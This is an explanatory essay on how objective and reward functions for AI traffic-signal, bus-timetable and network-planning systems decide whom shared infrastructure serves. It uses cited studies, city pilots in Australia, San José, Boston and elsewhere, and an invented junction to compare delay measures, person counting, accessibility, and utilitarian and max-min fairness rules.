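# Specifying objectives for AI systems that allocate shared public infrastructure

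## How an optimising system runs a shared public service

Public authorities increasingly use optimising software to run parts of a city. Such a program scores many possible plans for a service, then carries out or recommends the one that scores best. Traffic departments use it to time signals, bus companies to draw up timetables, and planners to compare possible rail lines. Electricity grid operators use it to decide which power stations run and when. In every case somebody has to define a good plan in terms a computer can calculate, and that definition affects who is served first.

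Any of these systems can be described by the information it takes in, what it can change, how it scores a plan and how it searches for a better one.

### Inputs, actions and scores

A system that runs a set of traffic lights, for example, takes measurements from detectors and can change which movements have green and for how long. At most sites, the detectors are wire loops under the road surface that register vehicles above them. Newer sites also have cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers call a group of movements that get green together a phase, and one full run through the phases a cycle.

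The score comes from an objective function, a formula that gives each possible plan a number, which the system tries to make as good as possible. A simple objective function for traffic lights adds up the waits of all the vehicles that pass in the next few minutes:

J(x) = w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + wₙ(x)

Here x is a plan, and w₁(x) is how long the first vehicle waits under that plan. The system looks for the x with the smallest J. Pedestrians do not appear in the formula, so keeping them at the kerb for three minutes does not worsen a plan's score. A full bus counts as much as a car with one person in it, so it matters whether the formula counts vehicles or people.

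A constraint is a limit that a plan must respect whatever its score. For example, two crossing streams of traffic may never have a green light together, and a pedestrian phase must last long enough for a slow walker to reach the other side. People set and revise these limits, even though they can look like facts of engineering. In *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026), the City of Moreton Bay announced that its new signals would shorten the changeover between conflicting movements, including the moment when every light is red, while keeping safe margins. Part of the time drivers are expected to save at that junction therefore comes from a changed limit rather than from better optimisation.

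Objectives also depend on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the goals people care about. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports in its headline a cut in risk of more than 30 per cent at a crossing in Manly, a Sydney suburb where thermal cameras and adaptive lights help ferry crowds cross. The headline is based on the number of people who step out on the flashing red man, which fell by 34 per cent by the government's own count. Fewer people stepping out late probably means fewer people hurt, but nobody there has shown that injuries fell by a third, and the two numbers need not change together.

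### From seconds to decades

Traffic signals make decisions every few seconds. Engineers usually classify them by how much they respond to traffic, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) does. Fixed-time signals follow preset timings. Actuated signals react to detectors, for example by holding a green while cars keep arriving. Adaptive signals recalculate their timings as demand changes.

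Adaptive control long predates the current interest in AI. According to the NRMA, an Australian motoring organisation, Sydney's signals send detector readings to a computer system called SCATS, which searches for the most efficient timings at single junctions and across the network. ACS Information Age's *AI-powered traffic lights to free up congested roads* describes conventional controllers as time-based schedules that take no account of traffic volumes, which is true of fixed-time signals but not of SCATS. The difference matters when a supplier promises a percentage improvement, because almost any system that responds to traffic will look good compared with a fixed timetable.

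Routes and timetables for buses or trains change perhaps a few times a year, so the system can spend hours computing them. It uses passenger counts, road speeds at different times of day, and the number of vehicles and drivers. It can change the routes, how often buses or trains run, and which vehicle makes each trip. The objective typically weighs passengers' waiting and riding time against the cost of the service, while the size of the fleet and the legal limits on drivers' hours are constraints.

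Suppose a computer assigns a town's 12 buses to two routes, and a round trip on either takes an hour. With six buses on each route, a bus comes every 10 minutes, and someone who turns up at random waits 5 minutes on average. If the computer moves two buses to the busier route, the average wait falls to 3.75 minutes there and rises to 7.5 minutes on the quieter route. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many people use each route and on whether the objective includes anything besides total waiting time.

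Designing a whole network, such as a metro or a set of new roads, commits a city for decades. The computer uses forecasts of where people will live and work to choose which links and stations to include. It scores each network by the benefits that planners expect over its lifetime, minus the cost of building and running it. Thirty candidate links, each of which the city may build or leave out, give more than a billion possible networks, and judging even one properly requires a forecast of how travellers would respond. Planners therefore examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Mistakes are also harder to correct than in signal timing, where an engineer can undo a bad plan the same afternoon.

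Some authorities now intend to use AI at several of these timescales. In Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026), an official of Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority describes signals that will anticipate congestion, along with AI support for planning buses, the metro and marine transport. He expects the system, which is still under construction, to cut congestion by at least 10 per cent.

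### Older optimisation and learned control

The word "AI" in announcements of this sort covers quite different ways of searching for a plan.

The older way uses an explicit model of traffic, a set of equations for how queues grow and shrink, to compare the options each time a decision is due. One example is ImFlow, a commercial signal system. Its manufacturer, SWARCO, explains in *IMFLOW* that the system minimises a cost function over a finite horizon, a method called model predictive control. Such a system predicts traffic for a short period ahead, finds the sequence of greens with the lowest cost, carries out the first part of that sequence, and then starts again with fresh measurements. The cost function is an objective function in which lower is better, and traffic engineers can write a city's priorities into it. In *Policy based traffic light control*, Vreeswijk, Wismans and Tutert used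 ImFlow to rank streams of traffic according to the groups that public policy favoured. They concluded that signals could serve policy more effectively this way, though conditions at the junctions limited how far they could do so.

Other older methods search by systematic trial and error instead of calculating carefully at every step. A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps a collection of timing plans, combines the better ones, makes a few random changes and repeats the process.

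Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a system by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The objective is a reward function, which gives the system a score at each step. Training produces a control rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. The technical literature calls this rule a "policy", which could be confused with public policy in a discussion of public services. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) avoids the term for a similar reason.

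Rewards that come sooner commonly count for more than rewards that come later, a practice that Gilbert and colleagues describe under its usual name of discounting. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the system learns to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Say γ is 0.9 and the lights make a decision every five seconds. A second of waiting that happens 50 seconds from now then counts for only about 35 per cent of a second of waiting now. A developer may pick 0.9 because training goes smoothly with it, and will have decided in passing how much a queue in the near future matters.

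Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, describe a learned controller for a four-way junction. Its inputs are the phase it last showed, the longest current wait on each approach, any emergency priorities, and a "pressure" for each of the 16 ways through the junction. Pressure is the share of the detection zone filled by the queue on the way in, minus the share filled on the way out. If cars fill 80 per cent of the zone on the northern approach and 30 per cent on the eastern exit, the pressure from north to east is 0.5, and a green there will move people. A negative pressure means the exit is fuller than the entrance, so a green would mostly push cars into a blocked street. The controller uses these inputs to choose one of eight phases. Its training accounts for traffic throughput, fairness in waiting, steady and predictable switching, and quick passage for emergency vehicles. Payra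 and colleagues acknowledge that these goals compete with one another.

An optimiser of the older kind evaluates its cost function every time it decides, so an engineer who changes a number in that function changes the next decision. A learned controller uses its reward function only during training. Afterwards it applies the rule it has learned, which is why it also needs less computing power on the street, as *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Changing the controller's priorities therefore normally requires a new reward function or special rules on top of the old one. SIGMA avoids this by using a language model to turn an operator's written instruction about an emergency into a set of priorities for the controller. Payra and colleagues tested it in a traffic simulator, on four junctions modelled after ones in Kolkata.

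Most of the evidence for learned signal control comes from simulators. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* lists several reasons not to consider it ready for real streets, including that many researchers train and test controllers on the same narrow range of traffic and often compare them with fixed-time signals instead of the control that cities mostly use. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) adds that a controller must handle traffic demand absent from its training and should not need training from scratch for each new network.

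Some learned controllers have run on real roads. *Clever AI-controlled traffic lights trialled* (Mahoney, 2022) describes a junction in the German town of Lemgo where the lights used reinforcement learning, although the claimed improvement of 10 to 15 per cent came from computer simulations. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger deployment, in which controllers trained in a simulator set 67 variable speed limits along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. The system started on 8 March 2024 and made about 35 million decisions in six months. Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, report a preliminary figure of 26 per cent fewer crashes relative to traffic. Learned control can therefore run public infrastructure for months, but a speed limit is easier to share out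 than a green light because it applies to everyone on the same stretch of road.

### Why shared infrastructure is a special case

Gilbert and colleagues introduce reinforcement learning with an imaginary video app that learns which clip to show next. Viewers can swipe away a clip they dislike or delete the app. A pedestrian at a red light has no similar option, because the next junction probably runs on the same system and most people cannot move house or change jobs to avoid a signal plan. People who rely on one bus route are in much the same position.

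Junction capacity is also limited, unlike the supply of clips on a phone. When one street has a green light, the street crossing it has a red one, so the two must share the 3,600 seconds in each hour. Some of that time is wasted. Mirjalili's *AI-powered traffic lights trialled* mentions an empty road with a green light beside a long queue at a red one, and a system that fixes this helps the queue without delaying anyone else. Once the waste is gone, shortening one group's wait means lengthening another's. A published average does not show how much of an improvement came from removing waste and how much from making other people wait longer.

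A supplier and a public body, not the people who use the junction, chose its objective, perhaps without seeing it as a choice. Mirjalili describes a junction by a school at half past eight in the morning, with a line of cars, a bus full of children, a cyclist, and pupils waiting to cross. Software can reduce the total waiting there, but it still has to put someone first. Gilbert and colleagues write that specifying rewards "often amounts to a decision of public policy", which seems right for a junction like this one.

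### What cities were using in 2025 and 2026

The City of Moreton Bay, north of Brisbane in Queensland, plans to trial a new traffic signal controller at one junction in the suburb of Petrie, which it calls an Australian first. Older Australian signals group traffic movements into phases that run in a set order. The new controller is meant to handle each movement separately and can favour particular kinds of road user, such as buses and cyclists. According to iTnews' *City of Moreton Bay to trial object detection and AI*, four cameras and two LiDAR sensors will monitor the junction for 12 months. The council will then try more complex sites and expects the whole pilot to end in early 2029.

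The trial does not appear to have started. In July 2026 the council promised installation "later this year", Inside Local Government's *Australian-first AI traffic lights signal new era for Brisbane drivers* still described it as "set to launch", and no news report of a start had appeared by that autumn. The supplier, Swarco, claims that its technology can cut waiting by more than 10 per cent, a figure that predates the trial. *Светофор сам решит, кому ехать* (2026), a Russian news item based on ABC reporting, notes that the public sources do not give the model's design, the safety criteria or a target for waiting times. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the lights in Petrie will use a learned rule or optimise in the older way, or how success will be measured.

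Brisbane plans a bigger pilot at 37 junctions for six months from early 2027. The council hopes to cut travel times by up to 15 per cent. As ПРАЙМ reported in *Австралия выделит средства на проект по управлению светофорами с помощью ИИ* (2026), human operators will keep control and can set priorities among cars, public transport, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

San José, California, already runs a narrower system. Transponders on the buses communicate with the city's traffic signals, and software from the company LYT gives an approaching bus a longer green or a shorter red (Local News Matters, 2026). The Office of Mayor Matt Mahan's *City of San José Announces 20% Faster Bus Trips Citywide Using AI* (2026) claims 20 per cent higher bus speeds across all routes, after a 2023 pilot on two routes that halved the time buses spent at red lights. These are the city's own figures, and the mayor's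 office gives none for drivers and pedestrians on the cross streets, some of whom presumably wait longer when a bus gets a longer green. The office also calls the system AI-enabled without explaining which part of it learns.

Residents who object to San José's priority can at least find out who decided on it, though. Route Fifty's *California city taps AI to improve public bus service and increase ridership* (2026) traces it to a 2022 council memorandum that committed the city to favouring buses and other full vehicles over cars with one occupant.

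Google Research's *Green Light* describes a system that uses driving data from Google Maps to infer how a city's traffic signals currently run, models the traffic, and recommends changes such as a few more seconds of green in one direction. City engineers accept or reject each recommendation, so the system does not control the signals itself. Google then counts the stops drivers have avoided and calculates the effect on emissions. It reports a potential for up to 30 per cent fewer stops and 10 per cent lower emissions. Google says these are early numbers, averaged from coordinated junctions, and that the emissions model treats all traffic as a single type of vehicle.

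The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports new signal timings at 114 junctions. With the traffic data company INRIX, the city measured an average of 20 per cent fewer unnecessary stops and 13.5 per cent less delay at the junctions it had most recently retimed. This is better evidence than the maximum Google gives, because the figures are averages and another company helped measure them. However, Boston is still a partner in the project and has an interest in reporting good results.

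Vancouver joined Google's Green Light program in July 2026, one of about 20 cities by then. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) stresses that Google has no connection to the city's signals and that its recommendations are not binding. Having an engineer review each change is a safeguard, but the recommendations start from driving data, so pedestrians' waiting time affects the decision only if the engineer considers it.

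### A junction to reason with

Real junctions come with too much detail for comparing objectives, so an invented one will do the work. A main road meets a side street. Every hour 900 cars arrive on the main road and 100 on the side street, each with one person in it. Five buses pass through with 40 passengers each, and 200 people cross on foot. That makes 1,400 people. The engineers have three signal plans, all of them safe, and know the average wait that each would produce:

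| Group | People per hour | Wait under plan A (seconds) | Wait under plan B (seconds) | Wait under plan C (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main-road cars (900) | 900 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Side-street cars (100) | 100 | 60 | 40 | 35 |
| Buses (5) | 200 | 60 | 20 | 35 |
| Pedestrians | 200 | 80 | 60 | 35 |

Plan A works best for drivers on the main road and plan B for bus passengers, while plan C gives pedestrians and drivers from the side street the shortest waits. A computer could run any of the three once someone told it what to count, but that doesn't settle which plan is best.

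## Turning convenience into a measured quantity

Engineers can use any of several measures to represent convenience at a junction, most of them quantities that a detector or simulator can easily count. These measures rise and fall together on an ordinary day, but they are not interchangeable as objectives, because an optimiser improves the one it is given even where that makes the others worse.

### What a signal controller can count

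Waiting time is the time that vehicles spend standing still. It is close to what drivers complain about, but a car creeping through a jam at walking pace is not waiting by this definition. Delay includes the creeping. *MoveLight* (2024) defines it as the extra travel time that signals cause compared with free-flowing traffic. A simulator can add it up second by second: if v is a car's speed and v_max the highest speed allowed, then in every second the car loses

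1 − v/v_max

seconds. A car doing 10 km/h on a 50 km/h street loses 0.8 seconds each second, while its waiting time stays at zero. The formula also counts it as a loss when drivers slow down for children outside a school.

A system that minimizes the sum of either quantity over all vehicles may neglect a lone vehicle. Suppose that changing the lights would stop ten main-road cars for eight seconds each, or 80 seconds in total. Leaving one side-street car to wait another 79 seconds for a gap then gives a lower total, however long the car has already waited.

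Queue length is the number of vehicles lined up at the signal. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) points out that wire loops in the road are enough to measure it. *Back to Basics* (2021) uses queue length instead of average travel time because it is available immediately, whereas average travel time is known only at the end of a simulation and seldom at all on a real street. But five cars that have just stopped give the same reading as five that have missed two green lights, and the controller cannot detect a queue's growth beyond the last detector.

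Throughput is the number of vehicles that clear the junction in a given time. When there is enough green time, almost any sensible timing has the same throughput, because every car that arrives eventually leaves. Su and Deng (2026), in *LightSim*, trained controllers on four different rewards at one simulated junction. The number of vehicles served ranged only from 17,938 to 17,943, yet the controller trained on throughput produced about two and a half times as much queueing as the best one. *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (2026) uses throughput as its only measure, on the grounds that it moves inversely with delay until traffic saturates the junction. Su and Deng's figures are hard to reconcile with that claim. In saturated traffic, throughput does distinguish good timings from bad, but the easiest way to raise it is to keep the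 widest road moving and make the side street wait.

Average speed, usually divided by the speed limit, reflects creeping traffic, but averaging can hide one car's long wait. If nine cars travel at the limit and a tenth car is stopped, the score is 0.9 whether that car has been stopped for five seconds or five minutes. A controller can also raise the average by keeping slow vehicles off the measured stretch, for example by stopping them from merging.

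The SIGMA controller uses pressure, which compares how full the road into a junction is with how full the road out of it is. A well-known control rule called MaxPressure gives green to the movements with the most pressure. Pressure does not account for the time lost when the lights change. Su and Deng let MaxPressure change them after as little as five seconds of green, and the average delay was 1.1 seconds when the simulated traffic moved off instantly. When they added random arrivals and two seconds for drivers to get going, each change wasted seven seconds and the average delay rose to 40.7 seconds. They made up for what pressure leaves out with a tighter constraint, raising the minimum green to 15 seconds, which cut the delay to about half a second.

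### Rankings depend on the yardstick

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues wanted to know which quantity makes the best reward for a learned controller. They simulated a four-arm junction in Greater Manchester, using three and a half months of data from cameras at the site, and compared 12 rewards. They trained ten controllers on each reward, kept the best of the ten, and tested it 100 times at each of three levels of traffic, from 1,714 to 2,400 vehicles an hour. The yardstick was the average time that a vehicle spent stopped. These are some of the results, in seconds:

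| Reward | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, scaled by demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Waiting time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Change in waiting time | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| No learning (ordinary actuated signals) | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

Controllers trained to raise speed ranked first at every level of traffic, and those trained on throughput ranked last. Oddly, controllers trained to reduce waiting time (third row) did worse on waiting time than those trained to raise speed. In heavy traffic, the controllers trained on waiting time were barely better than ordinary actuated signals.

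Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest two reasons why speed may work better than waiting time as a reward. Speed describes the present moment, while accumulated waiting also reflects earlier moments, which makes it harder for the system to learn what its last action achieved. A reward based on stopped time also doesn't count slow-moving cars. Because the system has to learn from the reward, the best measure of a junction's performance may be a poor reward for training.

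The ranking is somewhat uncertain. It uses the best of ten training runs for each reward, which overstates typical performance, and in light traffic the gap between the speed and queue-length rewards is about as large as the ordinary variation between tests. The comparison also left out pedestrians, as well as pressure, because measuring pressure requires data from beyond the junction.

Later comparisons have not kept speed in first place. Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, trained controllers on four rewards at one simulated junction, three times each, and scored them in several ways:

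| Reward | Average wait (seconds) | Average queue (vehicles) | Vehicles served | CO₂ (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 320.1 | 79.8 | 381 | 28.4 |
| Queue length | 9.3 | 13.6 | 654 | 16.8 |
| Change in waiting time | 4.4 | 13.6 | 656 | 16.2 |
| Average speed | 16.7 | 13.0 | 664 | 14.3 |

The reward based on change in waiting time, which was among the worst in 2020, now gives the shortest wait. The speed reward that Mundane and colleagues propose is best on the other three measures, though its lead on queues is too small to be meaningful.

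The controller trained on waiting time performed terribly, with a wait of 320 seconds. But it also had the lowest average travel time, 22.6 seconds, so anyone choosing a controller by travel time alone would have picked it. The two figures cannot describe the same vehicles. The travel time probably covers only the vehicles that got through, and the controller had probably settled on giving one street nearly all the green.

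Su and Deng compared four rewards and found that training on pressure produced shorter queues than training on queue length itself. Throughput did worst, as it had in Manchester. The studies differed in their simulators, traffic and training settings as well as their rewards. Throughput and plain waiting time have done poorly as rewards more than once, but the best reward has varied with the study and the measure used to judge it. A city would do better to test several rewards on a model of its own junction and score each on more than one measure.

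### Vehicles or people

All the measures so far count vehicles. Delay can be added up over people instead, and at the invented junction that changes the winner. The table gives the total delay in seconds per hour for four ways of counting:

| What counts | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle once | 15,300 | 22,100 | 35,175 |
| Each vehicle once, plus pedestrians | 31,300 | 34,100 | 42,175 |
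| Everyone in a vehicle | 27,000 | 26,000 | 42,000 |
| Everyone | 43,000 | 38,000 | 49,000 |

Plan A has the lower vehicle delay in the first row, but plan B has the lower person delay in the last, even though the traffic and the waits are the same throughout. The rows between them show that counting bus passengers changes the result, since plan A stays ahead when pedestrians are added but each bus still counts as one vehicle.

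The result also depends on how full the buses are. With 40 passengers on each bus, plan B causes clearly less person delay. With 15 the two plans tie, and with fewer, plan A causes less. An operator who wants to minimise person delay therefore needs to know how many people are on the buses at different times of day, because a single average could favour the wrong plan every evening.

Few researchers have trained controllers to count people. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 papers on learned control of several junctions at once and found only two with pedestrians in the reward. Their own reward is the negative of

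people in vehicles moving slower than 5 km/h + pedestrians waiting to cross

with each person counted once. They tested it in a simulation of three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne. In off-peak traffic, it cut total person delay by 37 per cent compared with a fixed-time plan, and the average pedestrian's wait fell from 317 to 77 seconds. The fixed plan was a weak opponent, since few cities would tolerate keeping pedestrians waiting for more than five minutes. Against the best of the learned controllers from earlier research, the improvement was 12 per cent.

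Pedestrians had a shorter wait under another learned controller in the same test than under the one that counted everyone. That controller got them across in 46 seconds on average, but it delayed each vehicle by 156 seconds instead of 98. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to many more people being in vehicles than on foot, which means that a reward that counts each person once mostly serves vehicles. Including people on foot in the count does not settle whether the result is fair to them.

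### What the sensors leave out

A simulator can provide everyone's position, but at a real junction the only data come from its sensors. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) uses traffic data from sensors under a junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road, which count passing vehicles, and models every vehicle as a passenger car. Its reward combines vehicles served, queues and waiting time. A developer who wanted to include pedestrians in the reward would have no measurements of them in data like these.

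Most signals detect pedestrians by a push button, if at all. The button registers that somebody wants to cross, but not how many people are waiting. In *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) show that this can lead to very long waits for pedestrians. They added pedestrians to the Manchester simulation and tested 30 rewards, with a button as the controller's only information about them. One reward gave equal weight to vehicle delay and pedestrian waiting time. In normal traffic, the controller trained on it kept vehicles waiting 6.4 seconds on average and pedestrians about 850 seconds.

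Each test lasted 1,800 seconds. A pedestrian who arrives at a random moment and never gets a green signal waits 900 seconds on average before the test ends, so the controller had practically stopped serving pedestrians. Putting 95 per cent of the weight on pedestrians cut their wait to 26 seconds and raised the vehicle wait only to 7.9 seconds. Nobody looking only at the vehicle figures would have noticed a problem with the first version, because it had the shortest vehicle wait of all 30 rewards in normal traffic.

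Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton found that rewards based on speed or queues served both groups reasonably well without such an adjustment. Speed-based rewards produced the lowest waits overall, with queue-based rewards close behind.

The trial in Manly replaced the button's yes-or-no signal with a count of the people waiting. The crossing, at The Esplanade and Belgrave Street, is next to a wharf with 800 ferry services a week, and the crowd can grow from a dozen to more than a thousand within minutes. Thermal cameras estimate its size and send the figure to Sydney's SCATS system, which gives pedestrians a green man more often or for longer when a crowd builds up.

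A longer green man would by itself produce some of the 34 per cent fall in people stepping out on the flashing red man, because more of the crowd can set off before the flashing starts, though this still benefits the people crossing. The NSW Government announced the trial with the words "Wait less", but did not report waiting times, the length of the trial, the number of people observed, the effect on drivers or the results at a similar crossing without cameras. The trial shows that a signal system already in use can respond to the size of a crowd, but the effect on convenience remains unmeasured. A second site, near a high school in Parramatta, is meant to test the detection of vehicles and bicycles as well.

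Better sensors also miss some people. Zhang and colleagues mention counting pedestrians with Bluetooth scanners, which would miss anyone without a Bluetooth device, such as many young children. An operator who buys sensors partly decides whom the objective can include, often years before anyone writes that objective.

### Converting a journey into minutes

Waiting at a red light is only a small part of what makes a bus journey convenient or miserable. Passengers also walk to the stop, wait there, stand in a crowd, change buses and worry about arriving late. Public transport planners combine these into a generalised cost, which expresses a whole journey in equivalent minutes of riding in a seat. A simple version is

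G = riding time + 2 × waiting time + 5 × number of changes

with all times in minutes. Morozov, Kozliak and colleagues (2026), in *One Rule to Bring Them All*, describe a method with these weights. A direct bus with a 5-minute wait and a 30-minute ride takes 35 minutes by the clock and costs 40 equivalent minutes. Suppose two connecting buses take 32 minutes, of which 11 are waiting and 21 riding. That journey costs 21 + 22 + 5 = 48. The connection is quicker, but a planner who used this formula would expect most passengers to prefer the direct bus.

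Fuller versions add walking time, with a minute of walking usually counting for more than a minute of sitting. Crowding multiplies riding time, so with a factor of 1.5 for standing in a packed bus, 20 minutes would count as 30. Unreliability adds minutes based on how much arrival times vary, because a passenger who must not be late has to leave early every day. Fares can also be added once someone has assigned a money value to time.

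The weights come from people's choices. In a stated-preference survey, researchers show people pairs of imaginary journeys and ask which they would take. In a revealed-preference study, they look at what people really did, using travel diaries or ticket records. They then fit a model that gives each journey a utility, a number for how attractive it is. For example:

U = −0.04 × riding − 0.08 × waiting − 0.20 × changes

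These numbers are invented, but the method is standard. Dividing each coefficient by the riding coefficient gives the weights. A minute of waiting counts as much as two minutes of riding (0.08/0.04), and a change counts as much as five (0.20/0.04). In the common logit model, the share of people who choose journey 1 over journey 2 is 1/(1 + e^(U₂ − U₁)). For the two journeys above, the model predicts that 58 per cent of people would take the direct bus. The other 42 per cent would take the connection, but applying a single set of weights to everyone treats them as preferring the direct bus too.

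People who answer a survey do not have to live with their answers, so they may say one thing and do another. Real choices are more trustworthy, but they exist only where people had alternatives. Someone with no car and only one bus route may take the bus even if she hates the wait, so her choice reveals very little.

The average is especially misleading for disabled travellers. For most passengers, changing trains is a nuisance equivalent to about five minutes, but a wheelchair user at a station without a lift cannot continue the journey, and no number of minutes expresses that. Similarly, the crowding factor measures discomfort, but a wheelchair user may be unable to board a full bus and have to wait for the next one.

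Suppose 100 people use a direct bus, and the operator replaces it with a connection that saves eight minutes of riding but requires one change with hardly any wait. The formula gives a gain of three minutes each, or 300 in total. Five of the 100 cannot manage the change and stop travelling. The operator next counts 95 passengers, all better off. The five who lost most are missing from the data because ticket records and onboard surveys cover only people who still travel.

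An operator can reduce this problem by surveying households as well as passengers, and by asking about journeys people wanted to make but didn't. It can also estimate separate weights for people who travel differently. Weights are unsuitable for some needs. For example, it makes more sense to require a step-free route than to assign a penalty to its absence.

The available data can also change the weights for reasons unrelated to passengers. Morozov and colleagues used standard test networks that have no timetables, so they could not calculate waiting times. They substituted a fixed five minutes for each change and dropped the double weight on waiting. That was a reasonable way to compare networks, but it treats an hourly bus as just as convenient as one that comes every five minutes.

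### Moving easily and reaching places

Generalised cost measures how hard a journey is, and signal delay measures how much a junction slows it down. Neither measures whether people can get to the places they need. If traffic in one town moves at 50 km/h and the clinic is 20 km away, the trip takes 24 minutes. If traffic in another moves at only 20 km/h but the clinic is 3 km away, the trip takes nine minutes. The second town has better access to the clinic, even though movement is easier in the first.

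California has changed an official measure partly for this reason. Its environmental law requires public agencies to review the effects of new projects, and for decades they commonly judged the effect on traffic by "level of service", which grades roads from A to F. At a signal, the grade depends on average delay per vehicle, so plan A would get a better grade than plan B at the invented junction. The state legislature passed SB 743 in 2013 to replace this measure, and the new rules have applied statewide since July 2020. Vehicle delay alone no longer counts as environmental harm. Reviewers now generally look at vehicle miles travelled, which is how much driving a project causes.

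The two measures can rank the same projects in opposite orders. For example, households in a hundred new flats beside a city-centre station might each drive 15 miles a day, while households in a hundred new houses at the edge of the city might each drive 50. The flats would do badly on level of service because they add cars to an already busy junction. The houses would pass easily because they open onto an empty road, even though they cause 5,000 miles of driving a day and the flats cause only 1,500. Under the old measure, the developer of the flats might have had to pay for a wider junction, which takes longer to cross on foot, and a new bus lane could count as an environmental harm because it slowed cars.

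Vehicle miles travelled is still a proxy, because the total falls both when a new grocery shop lets people walk and when someone who can't afford petrol stays at home. SB 743 is also limited in scope. Agencies keep some discretion over how to assess road-widening projects, and cities may still use level of service for planning decisions outside environmental review.

A more direct approach is to count what people can reach. If O_j is the number of opportunities, such as jobs or clinics, at place j, then the accessibility of place i is the sum of O_j over all places within, say, 30 minutes of i. An optimiser can use a number like this as its objective. The 30-minute limit is somewhat arbitrary, since a clinic 31 minutes away is not counted at all.

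Morozov and colleagues tried a related objective for bus networks. For each stop, they weighted the travel time to every other stop by the demand for that trip, then took the median. Their connectivity score is the average of these medians, and lower is better. They then used software to design 15 routes for Tartu, an Estonian city of about 98,000 people, with different objectives. They had no trip records, so they estimated demand from where people live and where services are. This avoids counting only people who already travel, but it assumes that everyone in a neighbourhood travels alike.

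| Result in Tartu | Designed for passengers' travel time | Designed for connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity score (lower is better) | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| Stops reachable in 30 minutes, on average | 126.9 | 121.6 |
| Trips with more than two changes | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| Running time of all routes (minutes) | 1,432 | 1,541 |

The network designed for connectivity scored slightly worse on connectivity than the one designed for travel time. It also reached fewer stops and cost more to run. Its one clear advantage was a higher value on a mathematical measure of robustness.

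That does not show that accessibility is a bad objective, because the search returned a network with a score of 13.5 when one with a score of 13.2 was possible. The search for the lowest operating cost also missed a better network. Its design needed 1,328 minutes of running time, while another in the same experiment needed 1,205. Differences of this size probably reflect the search more than the objectives.

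The case for designing for connectivity was stronger in one of the artificial test cities. The network designed for it needed a third less running time than the one designed for travel time, though average journeys were about three minutes longer. It still reached fewer stops within 30 minutes, 64 against 69. In both places the software counted stops rather than clinics or schools, and gave little weight to trips with low estimated demand, so a hard-to-reach village would hardly affect the score. Morozov and colleagues report that routes could zigzag or overlap even when they scored well, and they want planners to inspect such networks by eye before anyone decides they are fit for a city.

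## Turning fairness into a formula

Once an operator has decided what to measure, it has a number for every traveller and must combine these numbers into a single score for each plan. The rule for combining them determines whose gains can outweigh whose losses. Engineers, economists and philosophers have proposed several such rules, which give different results even when applied to the three plans for the invented junction.

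In the formulas below, wᵢ is how long person i waits, so lower is better. For things people want more of, such as jobs within reach, uᵢ is the amount person i gets.

### The total and the worst-off

The simplest rule is to choose the plan with the smallest total wait:

minimise w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Minimizing total delay treats a lost second as equally bad whoever loses it. The idea comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best choice is whichever produces the most well-being overall. At the junction, plan B is best by this rule, with 38,000 seconds of person delay an hour. But pedestrians wait 60 seconds under plan B while main-road drivers wait 20, and the rule would allow a much wider gap if enough drivers benefited. Someone may sensibly give up a minute today to save herself two tomorrow, but a pedestrian who loses a minute to drivers gets nothing back for it.

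The max-min rule considers only whoever is worst off:

minimise the largest of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ

Plan C is best under this rule because its worst average wait is 35 seconds, compared with 60 under plan B and 80 under plan A. However, it causes 29 per cent more person delay than plan B. Transport researchers usually credit the rule to the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the least advantaged. His argument only loosely fits this case, because he was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and the poorest people in a city are not necessarily the ones who wait longest at a junction.

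*Towards fair roads* (Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis, 2025) describes a disagreement between Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi that bears on this choice. Both considered what people would agree to if they did not know who they would be. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, and Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average. Someone who might be any of the 1,400 people at the junction would wait an average of 27 seconds under plan B and 35 under plan C, but under plan B they would have a one-in-seven chance of waiting 60 seconds. With so little at stake, Harsanyi's answer seems more natural. It is less convincing for people who always cross on foot, because they would get the long wait every time.

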